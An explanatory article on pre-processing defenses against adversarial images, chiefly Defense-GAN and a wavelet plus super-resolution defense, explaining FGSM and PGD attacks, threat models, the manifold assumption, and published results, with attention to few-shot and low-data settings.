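# Defense-GAN, super-resolution and other pre-processing defenses against adversarial images, and why they fail when data is scarce

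## What is a pre-processing defense, and what counts as having little data?

A pre-processing defense protects an image classifier by cleaning each picture before the classifier sees it. The cleaning step usually replaces the picture with a similar one that a neural network trained on ordinary images can produce. This should remove whatever an attacker added.

Pre-processing defenses did well in early published tests. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) raised one digit classifier's accuracy under attack from 21.7% to 98.8%. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) restored a photograph classifier's accuracy to 96% after an attack had left it below 1%. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) then tested both methods on classifiers that must learn new classes from a handful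 of images per class, and reported that the approach is "ineffective in the few-shot regime". How widely this result applies depends on how strong an attack the defense must withstand and which data are scarce, and papers differ on both.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier misclassifies it. The formal definition in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a human looking at the changed picture still gives the original answer, a condition most authors leave implicit.

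Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. With changes that a viewer can hardly see, they got the image network AlexNet to call a whole set of photographs ostriches. In another test, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made handwritten digits barely readable, but its accuracy fell to 0% with tailored changes roughly a sixteenth of that size. So a cleaning step that handles ordinary noise won't necessarily stop an attack. The weakness has lasted. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a recent theory paper, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

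The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how large the change can be. Most work on these defenses measures the change in the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), which is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image may change at once.

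Budgets differ between datasets, which makes scores hard to compare. Goldblum and colleagues used 8/255, while Samangouei and colleagues, who developed Defense-GAN, used 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255. The larger budget is defensible for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but the Defense-GAN team remarked that it makes pictures of clothing hard for people to classify too.

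Attackers find the change by turning the training procedure around. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the classifier's output for image x is far from the right label y. The attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which to push each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step that way and spends the whole budget on it:

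$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each value's gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes have such a large effect. If a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. For a 32-by-32 colour image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range.

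Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and corrects course along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made it the standard test, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. In the maximum norm, this means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers also clip values to the legal range of 0 to 255. Goldblum and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and took up to 20 steps of 2/255. Four such steps can take the original image to the edge of the budget, and any further steps let the attack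 change direction as the gradient changes.

Natural accuracy is the share of images a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a particular attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened scored 87.3% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Each figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack that follows gradients would do much better than PGD, because when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses were nearly the same. A cleaning step can make the gradient hard to compute, and in that case a high score may mean only that the attack missed images that would fool the classifier.

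### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system. This includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defense in mind. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but may be able to submit images and see its answers, which is often enough to fool it. In the black-box tests of Defense-GAN, the attacker started with 150 images, used the target's answers to label further synthetic ones, trained a substitute classifier on all of them and attacked the substitute. Many of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the target, because such examples often work on networks other than the one they were made for.

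"Gray-box" covers everything in between, and its definition varies. Samangouei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the design of both the network and the defense but not their parameters. Mustafa and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of the defense, so they made all their adversarial images against unprotected classifiers and only then ran the images through the defense. The second definition is more useful for pre-processing defenses because it isolates whether the attacker has planned for the cleaning step. It is also a lenient test, since later attackers who did plan for that step badly weakened Defense-GAN.

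### Changing the classifier or cleaning the image

Mustafa and colleagues sort defenses into two kinds. Let C be the classifier, $x_{\text{adv}}$ an adversarial image, and y its correct label. The first kind replaces C with a more robust classifier C′, so that $C'(x_{\text{adv}}) = y$. The second keeps C and puts a transformation T in front of it, so that $C(T(x_{\text{adv}})) = y$.

Adversarial training is the main method for building a sturdier C′. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by mixing FGSM examples into the training data, which cut one digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a contest:

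$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst allowed change δ for each image, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to withstand it. The method works, but every training step includes an attack, which took 7 rounds of PGD in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The network also needs more capacity than it would for ordinary classification, and it loses accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on these images with adversarial training and 95.2% without it. Protecting another classifier requires repeating the training.

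In principle, a pre-processing defense avoids these problems. The classifier needs no retraining, one cleaner can serve any classifier that handles the same sort of image, and the cleaner isn't designed for a particular attack. This is even more appealing in few-shot learning, where the classifier changes with every new task. Goldblum and colleagues tested the two cleaners partly because success would have made the compute-intensive training unnecessary.

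A pre-processing defense avoids repeated training, but the model that cleans the images must first be trained on images itself. Samangouei and colleagues trained theirs on the classifier's own training set of 50,000 images. Mustafa and colleagues advertise that their method needs no training, which is true for the user because its restoration network was already trained on a separate collection of high-resolution photographs.

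### The manifold assumption, and the generator that stands in for it

An image made of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static. Recognisable images make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, and they vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent numbers would allow, such as in an object's orientation, the lighting or the background. The manifold assumption is that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface, called the natural-image manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. In this view, an adversarial change pushes an image slightly off the surface, and moving the image back to the nearest point on it would remove the change while keeping the content.

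For that to work, the cleaner's approximation of the surface must pass very close to the clean picture, or cleaning will destroy detail that the classifier needs. The point on that approximation nearest to the attacked picture must also belong to the right class.

To test the assumption, Mustafa and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images. It told the two apart with 99.6% accuracy, and then classified about 91% of the cleaned images as clean. This is fair evidence that the attacks leave a recognisable trace and that the cleaner mostly removes it. It is weaker evidence about a manifold, because the detector may have picked up any regularity the attacks share, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. Szegedy and colleagues described the geometry differently, calling adversarial examples low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that a network represents.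 If some of those pockets lie on the surface of natural images, moving a picture to that surface would not necessarily take it out of a pocket.

Nobody can write the manifold down, so a defense needs a stand-in. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) that trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training plays out the game

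$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

in which the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes and the generator gets better at passing them off. The set of all images G(z) is the generator's range. Because z is short, the range is itself a thin surface in pixel space, and if training has gone well it runs close to real images of the kind the generator learned from. Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to lie near it and adversarial ones further off. The range can only reflect the training pictures, however, and this is how scarcity of data enters the problem.

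### Few-shot learning

A few-shot classifier has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled images of each. It is tested on small, self-contained tasks, which *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018) calls episodes. Each task has a training set of labelled "support" images and a test set of "query" images to classify. "Way" is the number of classes in a task and "shot" is the number of support images per class, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images. Random guessing on such a task is right about 20% of the time, so a score of 35% is only 15 percentage points above chance.

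A network can't learn useful visual features from 25 images alone, so it first trains on base classes with plentiful data and then adapts to the new classes. In meta-learning, the approach that Goldblum and colleagues study, this training consists of many practice tasks drawn from the base classes. They tested the pre-processing defenses with R2-D2, a method from the same 2018 paper, which freezes the network that extracts visual features and fits only a final linear layer to the support images. Twenty-five images are enough to fit that layer, but learning what a new class looks like is much harder for a generator, and 25 images may not be enough.

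### Three situations that go by the name "low data"

Sometimes the whole dataset is small, so a cleaner trained only on it has few images to learn from. One public collection of breast-cancer tissue images has only 162. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "limited data" when a generator has 50 to 5,000 training images. By comparison, a standard dataset for training face generators has 70,000.

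In the usual few-shot benchmark, only the new classes are short of images. CIFAR-FS, which the R2-D2 paper introduced, draws on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Most of those photographs belong to the base classes, which are available in advance. A generator could train on these, but it might not be able to reproduce kinds of object that were absent from its training data. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues call generation "few-shot" when the generator gets 1 to 50 images in total, whereas a 5-shot classifier gets 5 per new class plus thousands from the base classes. Goldblum and colleagues' experiment fits neither description, because they trained both cleaners on all the CIFAR-100 classes, including the new ones.

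A defender may also have no images from the target domain, the kind of picture the cleaner will have to handle, but have a model that someone else trained on other pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images. Mustafa and colleagues' restoration network was also a borrowed model, on a far smaller scale. The usefulness of a borrowed model depends on how much its training pictures have in common with the target domain. A model trained on holiday photographs may help much more with pictures of cats than with microscope images of tissue.

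## How does Defense-GAN clean an image?

Defense-GAN replaces every incoming image with the closest image its generator can produce, and the classifier receives only the replacement. The defense searches for that image, starting from random latent codes, because no formula gives it. Even when the incoming image hasn't been attacked, the replacement can be poor if the generator can't produce a close match or the search doesn't find one.

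### The algorithm

Samangouei and colleagues first train a GAN on clean images, without using their labels. They chose a variant called the Wasserstein GAN because it trains more stably than the original design. Its two networks play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator D now gives each image a score instead of a probability. D learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator G learns to reduce the difference. This training uses no adversarial examples.

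After training, the generator's weights stay fixed. Given an image x, which may or may not carry an attack, the defense looks for the code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

that is, the code whose image has the smallest sum of squared pixel differences from x. The search has four steps:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent, $z_{l+1} = z_l - \alpha \nabla_z \|G(z_l) - x\|_2^2$, where α is the step size.
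3. Compare the R resulting images with x and keep the one with the smallest error.
4. Give that image, G(z*), to the classifier.

The second step works much like an attack, except that the gradient changes the latent code instead of the image. Each gradient step makes the generated picture look more like x. In most of their tests, Samangouei and colleagues used L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 gradient steps per image.

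Defense-GAN restarts its search from several random codes because a single search can get stuck. Suppose x is an attacked picture of a 7. One search might end at a 9 that no small change to the code would bring closer to x, another at a 1, and several at different 7s. The defense keeps the picture closest to x, and more starts make it more likely that at least one of the pictures is a good 7.

The classifier can train on the original images, on their reconstructions, or on both. If reconstruction were nearly perfect, this choice would make no difference.

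### Why clean images should survive

Most images that reach a classifier carry no attack, so a defense that replaces all of them must do little harm to the clean ones. The argument that it does little harm rests on a theorem by the same three researchers. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that under ideal conditions

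$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2 \Big] = 0$$

where $G_t$ is the generator after t training steps. The distance from a clean image to the nearest image in the generator's range is the representation error, η. The theorem means that η shrinks to zero on average as training goes on. An exact search would then return clean images almost unchanged.

For generated images to have the same distribution as real ones, the networks need enough capacity to represent the data, and training has to converge. Kabkab and colleagues get convergence by assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every update and that every generator update improves the loss.

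The proof uses the fact that, once the two distributions are close, the generator has a positive probability density at every image that isn't very rare. A positive density at an image means that some code produces exactly that image, so its error is zero. The rare images that remain may have larger errors, but pixel values are bounded, so the errors are too, and these images add less and less to the average error as the distributions get closer.

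Kabkab and colleagues concede that the conditions may be too strict in practice, since bringing the discriminator to its optimum at every step may be numerically infeasible. The proof also assumes that the generator's output has a density over pixel space, but no such density exists when the code is shorter than the image, because the generator's range is then a surface with no volume. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but it guarantees little about any particular network.

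It also covers only clean images from the training distribution. For attacked images, Samangouei and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images, so reconstruction should reduce it.

### What projection does to noise

Let δ be the attacker's change, and suppose the search is exact. Some image in the range lies within η of the clean image x, and therefore within $\eta + \|\delta\|$ of the attacked image x + δ. The projection is at least that close to x + δ, which is itself $\|\delta\|$ away from x. So

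$$\|G(z^*) - x\| \le \eta + 2\|\delta\|$$

This is weak because it allows the cleaned image to be further from the original than the attacked image was. Cleaning helps only if most of the attacker's change points away from the generator's range.

A linear generator makes this easy to see. Let images have 784 pixels, as handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection do, and let the generator's range be a flat 20-dimensional subspace of that space. Any image or change then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. Projection keeps the first part and deletes the second. The squared error of the cleaned image is

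$$\|G(z^*) - x\|^2 = \eta^2 + \|\delta_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

where $\delta_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the attacker's change that lies inside the subspace.

Random noise spreads its energy (its squared length) evenly over all 784 directions, so projection keeps 20/784 of it on average, or about 2.6%. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.3 at random, the noise has an energy of about 70.6, and only about 1.8 is left after projection. But projection leaves a change unchanged if it lies wholly inside the subspace, because the result is another image that the generator can produce.

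A smaller subspace removes more noise but fits clean images less well. *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (Heckel, Huang and colleagues, 2018) measured this trade-off on MNIST with two trained, nonlinear generators, one with a 10-number code and one with a 20-number code. Without noise, the generator with the shorter code had the larger error, but as the noise increased, its error grew only about half as fast as the other's.

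Heckel and colleagues also proved that gradient search with a nonlinear generator can reduce noise energy to roughly k/n of its original size, where k is the length of the code and n the number of pixels, ignoring factors that depend on the network's depth and layer sizes. The result holds for networks with random weights whose layers grow fast enough, and *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) extends it to a wider class. The proof requires the algorithm to check at each step whether flipping the sign of the code lowers the error, because the error surface can have a false minimum near the negative of the right code. Defense-GAN has no such check and relies on its restarts.

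These results assume random noise, but an attacker chooses the change by following the classifier's gradient. How much of that change falls inside the generator's range has to be measured. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), which describes a related defense, gives a reason to expect little overlap. The generative model and the classifier are trained separately, so changes that fool the classifier should have little to do with changes that keep the image likely under the generative model. This is plausible if the attacker ignores the cleaner, but an attacker who knows the generator can search for changes inside its range.

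### Using the reconstruction error as an alarm

The search also produces a number that may reveal an attack. If attacked images do lie further from the generator's range than clean ones, a large final error is suspicious. Samangouei and colleagues flag an image as attacked when

$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 \ge \theta$$

for some threshold θ. A low threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

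The Defense-GAN paper computed the error for every test image and for a version altered with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Detection worked well when L and R were large, and R, the number of restarts, mattered a great deal. With few restarts, the search may end far from a clean image, making that image look attacked. Very small changes were hard to detect without many false alarms.

In the linear example, about 97% of the energy of random noise ends up in the reconstruction error, where the alarm can detect it. A change inside the subspace adds nothing to the error, so the alarm misses exactly the changes that the cleaner fails to remove. This makes the alarm a poor backup against an attacker who can find such changes.

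### The original tests

Samangouei and colleagues tested the defense on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. From each, they used 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They also used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, which they cropped and shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. The task there was to classify the person's gender.

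Defense-GAN evaluated attacks on four classifiers of different designs. It used FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for a small change that fools the classifier. The white-box attacker knew even the random starting codes. The black-box tests used two different substitute classifiers for each target. All FGSM attacks in the table had a budget of 0.3. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest accuracy across classifiers.

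| Images | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White-box FGSM | 96.2–99.7% | 2.2–33.1% | 95.6–98.9% |
| MNIST | White-box Carlini–Wagner | 96.2–99.7% | 3.2–14.1% | 91.6–98.9% |
| MNIST | Black-box FGSM | 96.2–99.7% | 21.3–80.5% | 88.4–93.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White-box FGSM | 74.7–93.4% | 8.2–13.9% | 62.9–89.6% |
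| Fashion-MNIST | Black-box FGSM | 74.7–93.5% | 20.7–51.3% | 37.2–60.8% |
| CelebA | White-box FGSM | 94.6–96.5% | 4.6–10.0% | 91.4–92.6% |
| CelebA | White-box Carlini–Wagner | 94.6–96.5% | 4.4–6.6% | 74.7–82.1% |

These results look excellent at first, especially on MNIST. The rise from 21.7% to 98.8% is for classifier A under white-box FGSM.

But Defense-GAN did better against white-box attacks than black-box ones, when it should have done worse, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A with Defense-GAN scored 87.9% under white-box FGSM and only about 48% under black-box FGSM with one of the substitutes. A white-box attacker could have used that substitute's images, so A's real white-box accuracy at this budget was at most about 48%. Without the defense, A did worse under the white-box attack, as expected, scoring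 10.2% compared with between 37% and 51% under the black-box ones.

The most likely explanation is that the white-box attacks got no useful gradient through the defense. To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker has to trace how a change in x affects each of the L search steps in turn. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as a strength. They reported that classifier A's accuracy on MNIST under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with L = 25 and 98.8% with L = 200. Computing this gradient takes a lot of work, which hinders attacks, but later attackers found ways around it.

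The black-box results are more believable, and they are mixed. Samangouei and colleagues compared Defense-GAN with adversarial training on FGSM examples of the same size. Adversarial training did better in four of the eight pairings of classifier and substitute on MNIST, and in six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. But its accuracy varied widely. On MNIST, one classifier scored between 11% and 21% with adversarial training, which was worse than with no defense and suggests that the training had gone wrong. Defense-GAN never did this badly on MNIST, so its advantage was consistency more than peak accuracy.

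The low black-box scores on Fashion-MNIST are partly due to the size of the attack. With one classifier, accuracy under Defense-GAN fell from 88.4% to 51.3% when the attack budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3. On MNIST, the same increase lowered accuracy only from 98.6% to 93.1%.

The CelebA test shows that the method can work on colour photographs, at least against these attacks. But the test was an easy one, because all the pictures show faces in roughly the same position and the classifier only classifies them as male or female. A reconstruction can lose a good deal of detail and still show a recognisably male or female face. Pictures of varied objects, such as those in CIFAR-10, proved much harder.

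### Tuning the search

The defender has to choose L and R. To see how they matter, Samangouei and colleagues varied each one on MNIST, using black-box FGSM at a budget of 0.3. With ten restarts and a classifier trained on reconstructions, the number of steps had this effect:

| Steps (L) | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
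| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

On clean images, a longer search always helped. Under attack, accuracy levelled off at around 400 to 800 steps and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to the reconstruction starting to reproduce some of the attack, because the search tries to match the attacked image.

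The linear example shows how this can happen. Gradient descent fits some directions in the generator's range much faster than others. Suppose each step closes 5% of the remaining gap in a strong direction and 0.1% in a weak one. After 100 steps, the search has recovered more than 99% of the component along the strong direction but only about 10% along the weak one. After 1,600 steps, it has recovered about 80% along the weak direction too. If the strong directions carry the shape of the digit and the weak ones carry fine detail, stopping the search after it recovers the shape but before it fits the detail filters out some noise that a complete projection would keep.

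It is hard to know when to stop, because accuracy on clean images keeps rising with more steps. The best number of steps also depends on the data. On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of classifier was most accurate under attack at 800 steps, with 55.2% accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack, which weakens the claim that the defense assumes no particular attack.

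Restarts had an even larger effect. With L = 100 and a single start, accuracy was only 70.4% on clean digits and 53.3% on attacked ones, so the search itself was causing errors on more than a quarter of the clean digits. Ten starts raised the two figures to 98.1% and 89.6%, and twenty to 99.7% and 94.6%. Ten starts of 200 steps used as many gradient steps as twenty starts of 100 but reached only 92.1% on attacked digits, so in this test adding starts helped more than lengthening each search.

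The tuning experiments also test the ideal-case argument. If reconstructions were nearly perfect, a classifier would score about the same whether it had trained on them or on the originals. On clean MNIST images with L = 200, the classifier trained on reconstructions scored 98.6% and the one trained on originals scored 97.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the scores were 91.5% and 83.7%. Even for small grey pictures of clothing, with 50,000 training images, the reconstructions differed enough from the originals to produce a gap of about 8 points.

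This search takes time. Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.17 seconds per image for 50 steps and ten starts on one graphics card. Going from one start to twenty raised the time only from 0.14 to 0.21 seconds, because the starts can run in parallel. But when Li and Ji (2018) ran the published code on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images for *Defense-VAE*, it took 442 seconds with 200 steps and ten starts, and doubling either number roughly doubled the time. Clean images take as long as attacked ones, so the defense would slow all of a busy service's traffic.

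No amount of tuning can make up for a poor generator. Samangouei and colleagues warn that GANs are hard to train and that a badly trained one lowers accuracy on clean and attacked images alike. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, provide some evidence for this. Their method runs a similar search but also rewards reconstructions that the discriminator rates as real. It minimises

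$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

where σ sets the balance between staying close to x and looking real. They repeated the cleaning with GANs that had trained for different lengths of time. The classifier's accuracy on cleaned images generally rose as the GAN approached convergence, although unevenly.

The choice of attack also made a large difference in their results. On MNIST, cleaning raised accuracy from 2% to 81% under PGD, but only from 2% to 15% under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. Samangouei and colleagues tested neither attack on Defense-GAN.

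### Other cleaners of the same period

Three related defenses differ from Defense-GAN mainly in what they use to clean the image. One is MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017), which uses autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input after simplifying it internally. The autoencoders train only on clean images, so their output should look like a clean image. Cleaning takes a single pass, with no search. MagNet also rejects images that its autoencoders reproduce badly, or whose classification changes too much after a pass through one. Meng and Chen found that an attacker who knew the autoencoder's parameters could fool MagNet every time. They responded by training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use, which raised accuracy from 0 to 80% against an attacker who couldn't predict the choice. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks"* (2017) soon reported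 that MagNet was not effective on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

PixelDefend has no latent code. Its cleaner is a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for the whole image. Song and colleagues look for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

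Finding an exact solution is infeasible, so the defense goes through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value within the allowed interval. Because of this limit, PixelDefend can only adjust the image it receives, whereas Defense-GAN generates a new one and may generate the wrong object. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, PixelDefend raised one classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0 to 46%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced accuracy to 9% with an attack aimed at the whole system.

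Defense-VAE replaces the search with a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a distribution over latent codes and decodes a sample from it. Unlike MagNet's autoencoders, it is trained to turn attacked images into their clean originals. Li and Ji made twelve attacked versions of each training image, using three attacks with four settings each. Defense-VAE cleaned 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442. It was also much more accurate on Fashion-MNIST under black-box FGSM, averaging 76.8% against 49.1%, but FGSM was among the attacks used to train it. When Li and Ji tested it on the Carlini–Wagner attack after leaving that attack out of the training, accuracy fell from between 74% and 87% to between 31% and 44%. Adding DeepFool, an attack that produces similar changes, to the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Defense-VAE is faster, but whoever trains it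 has to anticipate the attack, which isn't necessary with Defense-GAN.

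## How does the super-resolution defense clean an image?

The defense of Mustafa and colleagues cleans an image in a single pass, as Defense-VAE does, but without compressing it into a short code. It smooths the image lightly, then uses a super-resolution network to double its width and height, filling in plausible detail, before passing it to the classifier. Because the method keeps most of the original content, it can handle photographs of a thousand kinds of object, which are far more varied than the images used to test Defense-GAN. It can also keep part of an attacker's change.

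### From attacked picture to enlarged picture

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values to one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Apply a wavelet transform, which rewrites the image as a coarse version plus coefficients that record detail at several scales.
3. Shrink the detail coefficients and set the smallest ones to zero.
4. Invert the transform and convert the result back to red, green and blue.
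5. Enlarge the image with a super-resolution network called EDSR.
6. Give the enlarged image to the classifier.

The smoothing comes first because EDSR may not cope well with noise.

In the simplest wavelet transform, two neighbouring pixels with values 120 and 124 become their average, 122, and half their difference, 2. Repeating this on the averages gives detail at increasingly coarse scales. Smooth areas of a photograph produce differences near zero and edges produce large ones, so a few large coefficients hold most of the picture. Noise produces small coefficients everywhere, so removing small coefficients should remove more noise than picture.

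BayesShrink, an older denoising rule, decides which coefficients count as small. It computes a separate threshold t for each sub-band, a group of coefficients that describe detail of one scale and direction. The rule assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the picture, so that their variances add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{adv}}^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\rho^2, \qquad \sigma_{\text{adv}}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m^2$$

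Here $W_m$ are the M coefficients of the sub-band, $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the clean signal and $\sigma_\rho$ that of the noise. The threshold is

$$t = \begin{cases} \sigma_\rho^2 / \sigma_x & \text{if } \sigma_\rho^2 < \sigma_{\text{adv}}^2 \\ \max_m |W_m| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line covers sub-bands that seem to hold nothing but noise, and it deletes them entirely. Soft thresholding then pulls each coefficient w towards zero by t, stopping at zero:

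$$D(w, t) = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{|w|}\Big)\, w$$

If the noise deviation is 4 and the signal deviation is 10, the threshold is 16/10 = 1.6. A coefficient of 20 then becomes 18.4, and one of 1.2 becomes 0. In a sub-band with less picture detail, where the signal deviation is only 2, the threshold rises to 8 and a coefficient of 20 falls to 12.

Soft thresholding never moves a coefficient by more than t. In the first of these sub-bands, t is 1.6 and the noise is typically around 4, so much of the noise stays. The rule removes noise thoroughly only where the picture has little detail.

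The defender also has to guess $\sigma_\rho$. Mustafa and colleagues used 0.04 for every attack, or about 10/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that adversarial noise follows no preset noise model and depends on the image, which violates the rule's assumptions.

### A learned mapping instead of a search

EDSR comes from Lim, Son and colleagues (2017), who described it in *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution*. They trained it on pairs of images, each made of a high-resolution photograph h and a shrunken copy of it. The network M, with parameters φ, learns to undo the shrinking:

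$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_h \, \big\| M_\phi(\text{shrink}(h)) - h \big\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means the error is the sum of absolute pixel differences. EDSR has 43 million parameters in 32 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds a tenth of it to the block's input, so the network uses its capacity to add missing detail while passing the rest of the image through.

Once trained, EDSR cleans an image in one forward pass. Unlike Defense-GAN, it doesn't search for a latent code, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum and needs no restarts. Even if its training pictures contained no cats, it won't replace a cat with a dog. But its output isn't constrained to be a natural image.

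Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) tested smaller versions of the defense in *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge*. They explain that a network that learns to match real high-resolution photographs learns to produce natural-looking images, which lie on the natural-image manifold, so it should bring attacked images back to that manifold.

This argument has a gap, because the network was trained only on shrunken clean photographs, and the training goal doesn't constrain what it does with attacked ones. Training also favours networks that preserve everything in the small picture, since shrinking the correct output gives the small picture back. A network that preserved an attacked picture just as faithfully would also preserve the attack.

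### The original tests

Mustafa and colleagues tested the defense on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of three classifiers, they chose 5,000 images that it classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defense was 100%. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defense.

The table shows the results of the full defense, and of each half alone, for one classifier, Inception-v3. I-FGSM repeats the FGSM attack in small steps, much like PGD. DI²-FGSM also randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the attack, and MDI²-FGSM adds momentum, which steadies the direction of the steps. These three attacks had a budget of 16/255.

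| Attack | No defense | Wavelet step only | Super-resolution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 31.7% | 57.3% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 30.5% | 32.7% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| I-FGSM | 11.4% | 76.4% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| DI²-FGSM | 1.4% | 18.3% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| MDI²-FGSM | 0.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 31.7% |

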